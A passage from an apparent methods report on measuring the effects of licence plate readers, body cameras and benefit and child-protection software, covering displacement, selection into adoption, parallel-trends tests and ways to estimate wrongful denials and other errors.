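Comparing the towns with cameras to their neighbors gives an estimated effect of −10 − 6 = −16 thefts, but the true effect in the towns with cameras is −10. If there are as many neighboring towns as towns with cameras, the region has only 4 fewer thefts per camera town, a quarter of the estimate.

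A large national comparison group removes most of the contamination. If each of the 216 adopting agencies pushed 6 thefts into a group of 1,800 comparison agencies, the average comparison agency would gain only 0.7 thefts, and the estimate would be −10.7 instead of −10. But the estimate would still measure the local benefit, not the regional one, so even if the 11% reduction is correct for the 216 agencies, part of it may be theft that moved elsewhere.

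Researchers usually check for displacement in two steps. They first drop the towns that border an adopter and re-estimate the effect against distant towns, which gives −10 in the example. They then treat the bordering towns as if they were adopters too and compare them with the distant towns, which gives +6. If thefts in the bordering towns rise when the town next door installs cameras, and not before, displacement is the likely reason.

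Displacement happens in some settings. In a 2013 trial by Christopher Koper, Bruce Taylor and Daniel Woods, drug crime fell on routes that police had patrolled with plate readers and rose on routes where they had checked plates by hand. The Reason Foundation takes this as a sign that the crime moved.

Cameras can also help neighboring towns. Sacramento police told CBS News that many cars stolen there leave the city, so another town's cameras may find them. In Flock's regression, having 20 more customers nearby was associated with a 1% higher clearance rate, though agencies with many customers nearby may differ in other ways. If cameras reduce theft in neighboring towns, comparing against those towns underestimates the benefit. The neighbor check measures the net of both effects, so a result near zero could mean that neither occurs or that they cancel out.

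### The harms that need other records

Mourtgos and Adams say that their research does not address the costs of plate readers. Measuring the main harms would require records that few agencies keep.

| Harm | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Wrongful stops | For every alert: the plate as read and as it really was, why the car was listed, whether the officer checked, whether anyone drew a gun, and the outcome |
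| Misuse of searches | For every search: the officer, the plate, the reason and a case number that an outside auditor can verify |
| Immigration enforcement | Searches by or for federal agents, and immigration arrests by county and month |

The Los Angeles inspector general has recommended a standard way to document stops that begin with a license plate reader alert. To estimate how the readers affect wrongful stops, researchers would need the same information from agencies without readers, since officers there also act on bad list entries.

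Search logs often contain little information. Mourtgos and Adams describe a Missouri city where officers explained 85% of searches with a single word and tied fewer than 3% to a criminal case. Officers write these entries themselves, so the logs are another outcome that the adopting agency records. In Milwaukee, a detective assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of plate data now faces a charge over 20 searches of his own, which he had logged as "test" or "training".

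A count of known abuses does not measure the effect either. The Institute for Justice lists more than 140 cases of misuse, including wrongful stops, in its *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). But police misused databases before these networks spread. When Minnesota's legislative auditor examined the state's police databases in 2013, over half of the 11,000 users had run suspicious searches. Researchers would have to find out whether stalking and similar abuses increased after a department got the cameras or officers just switched databases.

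Evidence on the use of plate data for immigration enforcement has to come from outside the local police. A 2025 audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock data had reached federal immigration agents in violation of state law. Los Angeles police searched their own logs for "ICE" and "immigration" and found nothing, but that search would miss an officer who typed another reason. The inspector general cites a University of Washington report of a Flock pilot program that gave federal agencies access to local data without the local agencies' knowledge. The supplier's access logs are therefore as important as the department's. Displacement also complicates measuring this harm, because a camera in one town records drivers who live in others, including towns that rejected the cameras.

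### Canceled contracts

TechSpot reports that 214 cities and counties have dropped Flock cameras since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone, according to a count by Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group. These cancellations could provide a second test of the cameras' effect, as Chicago's shutdown did for gunshot detection. If the cameras reduced theft by 11%, theft should rise in these places relative to those that keep them. To find the cancellation dates, researchers could start with the Institute for Justice's (2026) database of contracts that local governments have canceled or not renewed since the start of 2025.

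These cancellations are not random, because reports of police abuse and public protest prompted many of them. A department under this scrutiny may change how it stops drivers and searches data at the same time. So many places canceled in one month that a change in national theft trends could coincide with the removals, though comparing them with places that kept their cameras would help separate the two. Texas and Florida have restricted Flock's use statewide, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. Those restrictions depend less on each town's theft trend, but they are only two decisions, however many agencies they affect.

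A city may also keep reading plates after a contract ends. Los Angeles let its Flock contract expire in 2026, but its contract with Motorola, which supplies 160 of its pole cameras, runs until June 2027. A researcher who looked only at the Flock contract would wrongly count the city as having no readers.

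## Why early adopters differ from late ones

Car thefts had been falling relative to other places for months before police agencies switched on their first Flock cameras, perhaps because agencies buy cameras when theft is at its worst. This concern arises in every staggered rollout because someone chooses the order. Chicago started with the districts that had the most gun violence, and Indiana left its most populous counties until later. Difference-in-differences handles some reasons for going first well and others badly.

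### What officials know when they buy

Comparing how rates change in early and late adopters removes permanent differences between counties, but not differences in how their rates would have changed without AI. Suppose fast-growing counties adopt AI first, and their caseworkers fall further behind each year, so wrongful denials rise by 5 per 1,000 cases a year while the rate elsewhere stays flat. A system with no effect will then appear to cause a growing harm, adding 5 wrongful denials per 1,000 cases in its first year, 10 in its second and 15 in its third.

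Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, worked out which reasons for adopting are harmless. Let ω stand for the information on which officials act. Parallel trends holds for every way in which they might use that information if and only if

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | ω] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)].

The condition is that knowing what the officials knew must not help predict how much the outcome would have changed without the system. Researchers can often find out what officials knew. The condition does not require them to reconstruct the rule by which a council, a sheriff and a budget office reached a joint decision, which they can seldom do.

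| What the decision depends on | What must be true without the system |
|---|---|
| Permanent features, such as size or wealth | These features do not predict how fast wrongful denials change |
| Last year's wrongful denials | On average, an unusually good or bad year carries over in full to the next |
| The expected gain from the system | Counties with more to gain would not have changed faster or slower than the others |
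| Anything, including next year's events | Every county would have changed by exactly the same amount |

The comparison counties' records will nearly always show that the condition in the last row is false, because those counties never all change by the same amount. A researcher who makes no claim about why places adopted AI therefore has no basis for assuming parallel trends.

### Buying after a bad year

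Officials often buy software because something has just gone wrong. For example, a county might have one bad year, buy a system, and then see its wrongful denials drop.

| Wrongful denials per 1,000 cases | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (with the system) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting county, as recorded | 50 | 50 | 80 | 55 |
| Adopting county, without the system | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Comparison counties | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

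The system added 5 wrongful denials per 1,000 cases. The rate was temporarily high in the last year before adoption, perhaps because a flu outbreak had emptied the office, and would have returned to 50 without the system. But measured from that year, the estimate is (55 − 80) − (50 − 50) = −25, so the system appears to have prevented 25 wrongful denials per 1,000 cases.

The size of the error depends on how much of the shock would have lasted. If ρ is the share of the county's excess that carries over to the next year, the rate without the system would have been 50 + 30ρ, and the bias is (ρ − 1) × 30. Ghanem and colleagues derive this product for the general case in which officials act only on what has already happened. If all of the excess had lasted (ρ = 1), the estimate of −25 would be correct. If half had lasted, the system would have prevented 10 wrongful denials. The system did harm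 only if less than one-sixth would have lasted. Researchers can roughly estimate ρ from counties that had similarly bad years but did not buy a system.

Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter noticed that people's earnings had typically fallen in the year before they entered job training, partly because the US Department of Labor had told the programs to enroll the unemployed. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (Marx, Tamer and Tang, 2022) shows how restrictive the parallel trends assumption becomes in such cases. When the outcome is yes-or-no, such as having a job, and everyone without a job enters training the next year, parallel trends holds only if nobody's employment would ever have changed without the training.

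An event study covering all four years would reveal the spike in year 3. Relative to that year, the gap between the county and its comparisons is −30 in both year 1 and year 2, when it should be zero under parallel trends. If the records begin in year 3, a researcher can't detect the spike. A researcher who does see it might use years 1 and 2 as the baseline, which gives the correct estimate of +5 here but would be wrong if the shock had lasted.

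Officials can also buy a system because they expect a bad year. Suppose a third of a county's caseworkers will retire next spring, and without a system wrongful denials would jump from 50 to 80. The county buys one, and wrongful denials rise only to 55. The comparison counties stay at 50, so the study estimates that the system added 5 wrongful denials, when it actually prevented 25. An event study would not reveal the problem, because wrongful denials were flat before the purchase. Selection on expected gains can cause this bias because the expected gain is largest where the old procedure is about to fail. If the gain depends instead on something permanent, such as the number of offices that have to share files, selection on it need not cause bias.

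Marx and colleagues make a similar distinction for officials who learn over time. A county that learns from its own records how badly its caseworkers are doing, and buys the software for that reason, is selecting on past outcomes. Learning how well the software works is much less of a problem for the comparison, provided officials learn nothing from it about how the old procedure would have performed. Waiting because a contract is hard to cancel, or buying when the price falls, is not a problem in itself.

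### Why flat trends before adoption are weak reassurance

Most researchers defend parallel trends by showing that the two groups moved together before adoption. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, examined how well this check works. He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals and could analyze 12 of them. Their most common formal criterion was that no single estimate from before adoption differed significantly from zero.

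He then calculated how steeply the groups would have to diverge, at a steady rate, for this test to detect it 80% of the time. In many of the 12 studies, a divergence that steep would bias the result by about as much as the published effect, and in some by more. The test would miss smaller divergences more often. In the worst case, a divergence that the test detected half the time produced a bias larger than the published effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

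An example shows why the test is so weak. Suppose the system has no effect, but wrongful denials in adopting counties drift upward by 3.9 per 1,000 a year relative to the comparison counties. The researcher has one estimate from before adoption and one from after, each with a standard error of 2. An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 from zero, so the test on the pre-adoption estimate misses the drift half the time. The post-adoption estimate is also significant half the time, which wrongly suggests that the system has an effect. With a valid test, this would happen only 5% of the time.

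Studies that pass the test can be more biased than studies in general. The earlier drift and the later change are both measured from the last year before adoption, so if the gap between the groups happens to be low that year, the drift looks smaller and the change looks bigger. In the example, if the errors in the three years are independent, the average estimate among studies that pass is about 4.7 instead of 3.9. Roth found that testing first made the bias worse in most of the 12 studies. For drifts that the test would catch half the time, testing first added as much as 103% to the bias in the first period after adoption and as much as 48% to the bias in the average effect.

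These figures apply to steady drifts. A drift that is getting steeper is harder to detect, because it is still small before adoption, and one that is flattening out is easier to detect. Journals may also prefer papers with insignificant trends, which would make the 12 studies worse than typical.

A longer record before adoption helps if the worry is that early and late adopters were slowly diverging. The World Bank blog Development Impact points out that a difference in trends has more time to emerge over a longer period, which is why 18 years of parallel food-stamp enrollment in Indiana is reassuring. A longer record helps much less if counties adopt in response to the previous year's events, because ten uneventful years cannot reveal a shock that began in the eleventh.

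### How large a departure would erase the result

Researchers can ask how large a violation of parallel trends would change their conclusion. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) does this by limiting how much the groups could diverge after adoption for reasons other than AI, based on how much they diverged before.

Let δₜ be the part of the gap in period t that has nothing to do with the system, measured from the last period before adoption, so that δ₀ = 0. One version of the limit is

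|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M × (the largest such change between consecutive periods before adoption).

With M = 1, the groups can diverge in any one period by at most the largest one-period divergence on record, and with M = 2, by up to twice that amount.

The earlier estimate was 12 additional wrongful denials per 1,000 cases. If the largest change in the gap before adoption was 2, the groups may have diverged by up to 2M in either direction in the first period after adoption, so the true effect is between 12 − 2M and 12 + 2M. By the second period, the divergence could have reached 4M. The table uses an estimate of 12 for both periods.

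| M | Effect in the first period | Effect in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 to 14 | 8 to 16 |
| 2 | 8 to 16 | 4 to 20 |
| 3 | 6 to 18 | 0 to 24 |
| 6 | 0 to 24 | −12 to 36 |

The first-period result disappears at M = 6, when the groups diverge by 12 in a single period, six times the largest divergence on record. This multiple is called the breakdown value. The second period's breakdown value is only 3, so evidence of lasting harm is more fragile than evidence of immediate harm, even when the estimates are equally large.

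These bounds leave out sampling error, which affects both the estimate and the measured departures. Rambachan and Roth's software, *HonestDiD*, accounts for both. Its worked example estimates how the 2014 expansion of Medicaid changed the share of low-income childless adults with health insurance. With M = 1, the 95% confidence interval is an increase of 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points. With M = 2, which allows a divergence twice the largest on record, the interval runs from −0.1 to 8.8, so the result stops being significant at a value of M just below 2.

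If the groups were already drifting apart smoothly, the researcher can instead extend that drift in a straight line and limit how much its slope can change from one period to the next. If the gap was widening by 3 a year, an estimate of 12 becomes 9 if the slope stays the same, or 8 to 10 if it can change by 1. Topper and Ferrazares used this method to test their estimate of dispatch delays in Chicago.

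The choice between the two limits depends on why places adopted, as the county with the bad year shows. Its largest departure before adoption was 30, so with M = 1 the first limit gives −25 ± 30, or −55 to +5, which just includes the true effect of +5. Extending the trend in a straight line gives −55, which is badly wrong, because it assumes that a county that jumped from 50 to 80 was on its way to 110. Rambachan and Roth suggest using what is known about the direction of the bias in such cases. If the county's rate could only have stayed level or fallen back by no more than the original jump, the range narrows to between −25 and +5, which still leaves open whether the system did harm.

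### Finding out why places adopted when they did

The best evidence about why some governments adopt earlier than others often comes from outside the outcome data. In *Learning About Police Bias*, Harrington and Shaffer (2026) studied the spread of police body cameras across North Carolina's counties from 2014 to 2019. Body cameras don't make predictions, but cities and counties buy them through the same councils and budgets as plate readers. Harrington and Shaffer read all the city council minutes that mentioned the cameras, as well as local news articles.

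The councils mostly argued about when and how to pay for the cameras, especially for storing the footage, and hardly at all about whether to have them. Funding therefore seems to have determined the timing, rather than politics or a change in policing priorities. By Marx and colleagues' reasoning, this does relatively little harm to the comparison, because a change in cost need not be related to how arrests would have changed without the cameras.

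The minutes also showed that an average of 2.1 years passed between the first discussion and the rollout. This delay makes selection on recent shocks less likely to cause bias. If the county with the bad year had taken two more years to install its system, its rates would have run 50, 50, 80, 50, 50 and then 55, and the ordinary estimate would have been the correct +5. The delay also means that other changes that prompted the decision have time to show up in the data before adoption. It does not protect against bias from something that happens in the month of the rollout.

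Early adopters in North Carolina still differed from late ones. They were more urban and more liberal, and had a larger share of Black residents. But before adoption, the two groups had similar levels and trends in arrest, conviction and incarceration rates. Harrington and Shaffer tested their result by leaving out ten counties that had just elected a new sheriff, then counties that adopted other policing reforms at the same time, and then counties that never adopted cameras. They also looked only at the nine adoptions paid for with federal money, which weakens the objection that counties able to afford cameras were improving in other ways. The main result held each time. After adoption, the rate at which Black residents were sentenced to prison fell by about 10%, with no significant change for white residents.

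They also followed Roth's advice and calculated which drifts their test could have missed. Most of their pre-adoption estimates ruled out the steepest drift that the test had a 50% chance of missing. This is much better evidence than reporting that no estimate was significant.

Officials may not say in public that they are buying cameras after a scandal, so council minutes can miss this motive. Harrington and Shaffer therefore also checked police killings, which had followed similar trends in both groups of counties before adoption. Minutes from the 216 agencies' towns could likewise show how many bought plate readers during a wave of car thefts, which is not clear from the installation dates.

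### Matching, synthetic comparisons and late adopters

When adopters differ from other places, researchers can use matching, which compares each adopter with places that resembled it before adoption, or gives such places more weight. This can work because, in the formula for the bad year, the bias is proportional to the gap between the groups if that gap tends to fade. Halving the gap then halves the bias. Ghanem and colleagues tested this on a job-training program for which an experiment provided the correct answer. The simple difference-in-differences estimate was far off, and adjusting for participants' characteristics brought it closer.

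Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the records. In *Body-worn cameras, police arrests, and racial disparities*, Headley, Baker and Kang compared 3,360 US police agencies from 2007 to 2016. Of the agencies that adopted body cameras, 46% were in the South and 8% in the Northeast, while each region had 28% of the agencies that never adopted them. The study adjusted for state and for the type and size of agency. This corrects for the regional imbalance, but it can't distinguish an agency that bought cameras after a controversial shooting from one of the same size in the same state that had no such shooting.

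The draft found fewer total arrests and no change in the racial shares of arrests. The version published in 2025 covers 697 agencies over 12 years and found that arrests of Black people fell but arrests of white people did not change significantly, according to Evidence for Justice's *Body-Worn Cameras, Officer Discretion, and Racial Differences in Arrests*. Both the measures and the sample changed, so the difference in results can't be attributed to either one.

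Matching counties on the outcome itself can correct for an adopter's bad year. If another county also jumped from 50 to 80, bought nothing and fell back to 50, comparing the two gives (55 − 80) − (50 − 80) = +5, the true effect. But matching on a single year can also create a bias. Suppose the adopters always have a rate of 80, and other counties usually have 50. The only counties that match the adopters are those having an unusually bad year. They fall back to 50 the next year while the adopters stay at 80, so a useless system appears to add 30 wrongful denials. Matching on several years reduces this risk, because a county that is always at 80 no longer matches one that reached 80 only in a bad year.

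A synthetic comparison is a weighted mix of places, like the mix of states that Wu and Meyer used as a check on Indiana. If an adopter's rate was 50 for years, an equal mix of a county at 40 and one at 60 might follow it better than either county alone. The method needs a long record, since a mix of many counties can fit a few years by luck. It also can't reproduce an extreme year, because no average of counties at 50 can equal 80.

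Another option is to compare early adopters only with late ones. This keeps whatever sets never-adopters apart, such as a council opposed to surveillance, from distorting the comparison, but it shortens the study. In Chicago, excluding the districts that never had sensors leaves no valid comparison after May 2018.

Late adopters may also have bad years just before they adopt. Suppose measured harm rises from 50 to 55 in the early county after it starts using its system, while harm in the comparison county rises from 50 to 80 in the year before it buys one too. The estimated effect is 5 − 30 = −25, so the early county's system appears to reduce harm because harm rose more in the comparison county. Researchers can reduce this problem by dropping the last year or two before each comparison place adopts, but this loses more data.

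No choice of comparison helps much when officials acted on something they foresaw but nobody recorded. A perfect match on ten years of wrongful denials would still give the wrong answer for the county whose caseworkers were about to retire, though the county's staffing plan would help.

### From early adopters to everyone else

Even a perfect estimate of a system's effect describes only the places that adopted it. Rambachan and Roth note that estimating the effect on everyone takes further assumptions about how effects differ between places. Suppose a system would prevent 10 wrongful denials per 1,000 cases in a third of a state's counties, change nothing in another third and add 10 in the rest. If counties can tell in advance how the system would affect them, the ones that benefit will buy it first, and a study of them will correctly find 10 fewer wrongful denials per 1,000 cases. If the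 state then requires the system everywhere, the average effect across counties is zero, and a third of them are worse off.

Early adopters can also suffer more harm than late ones, because they get the first version of the software and have nobody to copy. In Indiana, food-stamp enrollment fell fastest in the pilot counties, so judging the system by those counties would have exaggerated the immediate harm elsewhere.

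The reasons for adopting can also change over time. In Headley and colleagues' data, nearly three-quarters of the agencies that adopted body cameras by 2016 did so in 2014 or later, around the time a presidential task force recommended them and federal money became available. An agency that bought cameras in 2009 probably thought of the idea itself, while one that bought them in 2015 may have been following a national trend and may be less committed to using them.

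Effects also change as people learn. Harrington and Shaffer surveyed 203 North Carolina prosecutors and found that those who had worked with body-camera footage for longer trusted police reports less. With each additional year, the share of cases in which prosecutors felt certain of the facts after reading the report fell by 4.5 percentage points, although this is significant only at the 10% level. Harrington and Shaffer estimate that such learning accounts for about a quarter of the cameras' effect on racial disparities in incarceration. A one-year study would have missed most of the effect of learning.

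Later adopters may do better because the software improved, because staff gained experience or because the places are different. If one cohort adopts in 2019 and another in 2021, for example, researchers often can't tell from the data alone which of these explains the difference in results.

| Additional wrongful denials per 1,000 cases | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 cohort | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
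| 2021 cohort | – | – | 6 | 3 |

Perhaps the supplier's updates reduce the harm by 3 a year for everyone. Or perhaps each year of experience reduces it by 3, and the later counties are less vulnerable, starting at 6 instead of 12. Both explanations fit all the data, because the calendar year is always the adoption year plus the years of use. But they lead to different predictions for a county that adopts in 2023. If updates reduce the harm, it will be about zero there from the start. If experience does, the county will start with inexperienced staff, and the harm could be anywhere from 6 to 12 or more.

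The release dates of new versions would help to separate the effects of software changes from those of staff experience, because an update that reaches every county in the same month should change the results of all cohorts at once, however experienced their staff. Without such dates, the best evidence that early results will hold for later adopters is that they have already held for some. Harrington and Shaffer found broadly similar effects across 26 separate adoptions of body cameras. However, all 26 were in one state, and body cameras only record events. The effects of software that scores people could easily vary more from place to place.

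## Measuring errors and unequal treatment

Researchers who choose the right comparison counties still need to know how many of those counties' decisions were wrong. Benefit offices count denials and police forces count arrests, but they seldom record which ones were mistakes. A study that measures harm by counting denials can therefore miss a large harm.

### Why a denial rate is not an error rate

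Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 applications a year, 800 of them from eligible people. It denies 200 applications in the year before it installs a new system and 200 in the year after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denials of eligible people | 40 | 80 |
| Denials of ineligible people | 160 | 120 |
| Approvals of eligible people | 760 | 720 |
| Approvals of ineligible people | 40 | 80 |
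| Denials as a share of all applications | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongful denials as a share of eligible applicants | 5% | 10% |
| Wrongful denials as a share of denials | 20% | 40% |

If denials elsewhere also stayed the same, a difference-in-differences study of the denial rate would find no effect, even though wrongful denials had doubled. The denial rate can also rise while harm falls. If the system had led the office to deny all 200 ineligible applicants and only 20 eligible ones, the denial rate would have risen to 22% and wrongful denials would have halved. Arrest rates have the same problem, because a rise could come from arresting more people who committed crimes or more people who did not.

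The share of eligible applicants who are wrongly denied measures the risk to someone who is entitled to help. The share of denials that are wrong also depends on who applies. Suppose an office denies 5% of eligible applicants and 80% of ineligible ones. If 800 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, 40 of its 200 denials are wrong, or 20%. If only 600 are eligible, 30 of its 350 denials are wrong, or 9%, although its staff make errors at the same rate within each group.

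### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is an alarm or intervention in a case that did not need one, and a false negative is a failure to act in a case that did.

| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | The office denies an eligible person or accuses them of fraud | The office pays an ineligible person |
| Child protection | The agency investigates a family or removes a child when there was no danger | The agency leaves a child in danger |
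| Policing | Officers answer an alert when nobody fired a gun, or arrest the wrong person | The sensors miss a shooting, or the software misses a culprit whose photograph it holds |

A benefits study that treats eligibility as the positive result swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative", so readers have to check how each study defines them.

The two mistakes hurt different people, and agencies don't fear them equally. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that if a child protection agency overlooks a child in danger, the child may die and the agency may face bad publicity, so it has a reason to investigate too much. A needless investigation mostly burdens the family. A single accuracy figure counts both mistakes as equally bad, and it can improve while one of them gets worse.

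### When the truth depends on the decision

Selective labels are a problem because officials learn the truth about a case only if they make a particular decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the truth, Z is 1 if the decision reveals the truth and 0 if not, and Y is what the records contain. When Z is 0, Y is also 0, whatever the truth is.

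- **Benefits.** An office denies a family because a pay slip is missing. It never sees the pay slip, so it never learns whether the family was eligible.
- **Child protection.** An agency places a child in foster care. Nobody can then observe whether the parents would have mistreated the child at home.
- **Policing.** Officers learn whether a car contains drugs only if they stop and search it. They learn nothing about the cars that drive past.

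Adopting a new system makes errors harder to measure because it changes which cases have known outcomes. Suppose officers stop 100 cars and find 20 stolen ones before they get plate readers, then stop 200 and find 50 afterward. Their success rate rises from 20% to 25%, but the number of innocent drivers they stop also rises, from 80 to 150. The records don't show how many stolen cars officers failed to stop in either period.

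Researchers sometimes estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that cases with the same recorded characteristics are alike, whether or not officials acted on them. This fails if officials respond to something that isn't in the file, such as a child crying during a hotline call. Without the assumption, the data may give only a range. If an agency investigates 400 of 1,000 reports and finds 90 children in danger, the total in danger is anywhere between 90 and 690. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods for this problem, but better data on the missing cases would do more to narrow the range.

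### Deciding a random sample again

The most direct way to find errors is to draw cases at random and have experienced staff decide them again, with more time and information than the first official had. The sample has to include approvals as well as denials. In the example, a review of 100 denials from the first year would find about 20 wrong ones, and a review of 100 approvals would find about 5. Applied to all 200 denials and 800 approvals, these rates give 40 wrongful denials and 40 wrongful approvals. That means 40 of the 800 eligible applicants were wrongly denied, which is the correct rate of 5%. Staff who reviewed only the denials would find that 20% were wrong, but they wouldn't learn how many eligible people applied.

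Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) estimate in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that checking food-stamp cases costs about $100 million a year. Reviewers checked 45,467 cases in fiscal year 2023, which works out to roughly $2,200 each.

Small samples from each county are enough if there are many counties. Suppose 20 adopting and 20 comparison counties each review 50 denials before adoption and 50 after, and about 20% are wrong. One county's estimate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, which is too imprecise to use on its own. The difference-in-differences estimate from all 4,000 reviews has a standard error of about 2.5 points, though real changes in individual counties' error rates would increase it. A rise from 20% to 40% would still be easy to detect. At the federal cost per case, the reviews would cost about $9 million.

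Reviewers should not know whether a case came from a county with the system, because they may look harder for mistakes if they do. They should also work quickly, since families move and lose papers. If the office most often wronged the families who are hardest to find, the review will undercount errors.

### Testing software against the rules

Where the law leaves no room for judgment, researchers can check software without real applicants. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, tested a Pennsylvania website that tells people whether they probably qualify for benefits. They generated realistic households from census data, entered them into the site automatically, and compared its answers with those from eligibility rules they had written as code. The site predicted that every test household was ineligible for subsidized child care, although at least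 4.6% were potentially eligible.

This test avoids selective labels because the researchers know the correct answer for every household. They could also repeat it after each software update. But it can't detect a lost document or a caseworker's mistake, and it doesn't show how many real people gave up because of a wrong answer.

No legal rule determines the correct risk score, but researchers can compare the score staff saw with the score the model should have produced. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova did this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* for Allegheny County, where faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Hotline staff were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong. Counting wrong scores would therefore have overstated the number of wrong decisions.

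### Appeals, and the people who don't appeal

An appeal that overturns a denial is good evidence of a mistake, and agencies already count these reversals. But the count misses mistakes that no one appeals. If an office wrongly denies 40 people in one year and 10% of them appeal and win, it records 4 reversals. If it wrongly denies 80 people the next year and only 5% appeal and win, it again records 4, although the harm has doubled.

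A new system can change how many people appeal, because people need to know that they can appeal and why the office refused them. A federal audit for fiscal year 2023 found that the state had sent no notice in 7% of the food-stamp cases it closed or denied, and that 15% of notices were not specific, clear or understandable (Food and Nutrition Service, *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*). A system that sends vaguer notices could cause more wrongful denials and fewer reversals at the same time.

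Escher and Banovic add that people who apply for benefits are often vulnerable and have little political power, so even obvious errors can last. By their account, Michigan's unemployment agency took two years to correct its system's false fraud findings. People can't appeal the results of online screening tools, because those results aren't official decisions. Reversals still give a minimum count of errors, and a study could interview a random sample of people who did not appeal to estimate how many errors that count misses.

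### Official audits and the county level

The best-known audit of food stamps measures the wrong error for this purpose. Its payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits, divided by all payments. As Bauer and Schanzenbach point out, it does not count rejections of eligible applicants. A state can therefore lower its rate by turning away complicated cases.

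States will soon have a strong reason to reduce payment errors. The national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). As early as October 2027, states with rates of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs. A state that buys software to reduce these errors may tighten its manual checks in the same months, and a study of wrongful denials could mistake the effect of the checks for an effect of the software.

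The separate audit of denials and terminations had an overall error rate of 44.5% in 2023, but only 17% of the decisions were inaccurate. The rest of the errors were faults in notices, procedures or timing. In New Mexico, for instance, reviewers count an unclear notice as an error even if the denial was right, according to New Mexico HCA's *SNAP Performance Report* (2026). FNS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists state rates for 2024 ranging from 18.4% in Idaho to at least 82.3% in Georgia. Researchers can learn little about wrongful denials from these rates unless they separate inaccurate decisions from faulty notices.

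Neither audit normally produces county-level results. The number of payment cases that federal reviewers rechecked in 2023 ranged from 155 in Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin, or about six for each of Wisconsin's 72 counties. Even statewide payment error rates have an average standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Medicaid audits are even less useful because each state has one only every three years, according to *County Administration and H.R. 1 Implementation* (2026) by the LAO, California's legislative budget office. A county that adopts a system between two audits has no yearly results to compare.

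California is a partial exception. The 19 counties with the largest food-stamp caseloads review their own samples, according to Santa Clara County's handbook, *Quality Control Definitions*. State law also lets California penalize a county over payment errors only after a statistically valid review within that county, according to Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 15200.4*. The state's social services department put Sacramento County's payment error rate at 1.71% for October 2023 to February 2024, compared with 8.43% for California. Sacramento may be unusually careful. But a county that reviews its own work may also judge it leniently, which would bias a comparison if the leniency changed when the county adopted the system.

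### What happens to people later

Later events can reveal some mistaken decisions. If an office denies a family in March and approves it in April on the same income, the family was probably eligible in March. In child protection, researchers often use a new investigation within six months as a sign that a child was in danger at home.

These outcomes are easy to collect, but the decision can change them. *Ground(less) Truth* notes that researchers see only what happens under the decision that officials took. If an agency visits a family and arranges childcare, this help may prevent a second report, which makes the original alarm look false.

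 The paper, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), adds that an outcome such as foster care appears only for the families whom the agency chose to investigate.

Rare outcomes and voluntary use also make the tool's effects harder to measure. Haim and Vaithianathan found that consulting the risk score was associated with a rate of new hotline reports within two years that was 3.2 points lower in one comparison and 5 points higher in another, which covered fewer cases. Neither comparison corrects for staff choosing when to open the tool. The rate of removals from home within 75 days was 0.13% without the score and nearly three times as high, 0.36%, with it, but these rates represent only about 10 and 16 children.

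### Strict and lenient officials

Random assignment can help fill in the outcomes missing because of selective labels. If an agency assigns cases to officials at random, strict and lenient officials get the same mix of families, so researchers can use the lenient official's cases to estimate what would have happened in the strict official's cases under more lenient decisions.

In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2023), Baron, Doyle and colleagues applied this method to more than 200,000 reports of maltreatment in Michigan. The state's hotline sends each call to the worker who has waited longest, and local offices assign investigators in rotation. In an invented example of how the method works, each investigator handles 1,000 children.

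| Investigator | Children placed in foster care | Children left at home and investigated again |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 130 |
| Average | 60 | 146 |
| Lenient | 20 | 162 |
| Extrapolation to no placements | 0 | 170 |

New investigations rise by 16 for every 40 fewer placements, so an investigator who placed nobody would see 170 new investigations. This means 170 of every 1,000 children were in danger. The strict investigator left 130 of them at home, so 40 of the 100 children in foster care were in danger. The other 60 were safe, so the false positive rate is 60 out of the 830 safe children, or 7%.

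The result depends on the extrapolation, which is short in Michigan because many investigators place hardly any children. It also assumes that investigators affect later reports only through the placement decision. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) concludes that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are often too strong. Baron and colleagues also calculate ranges under weaker assumptions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applied the same idea to New York City judges.

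Researchers could measure a system's effect by estimating error rates in this way before and after adoption. But the method depends on officials disagreeing, and a risk score may make their decisions more alike. If software decides every case, researchers can no longer learn from the decisions of lenient officials.

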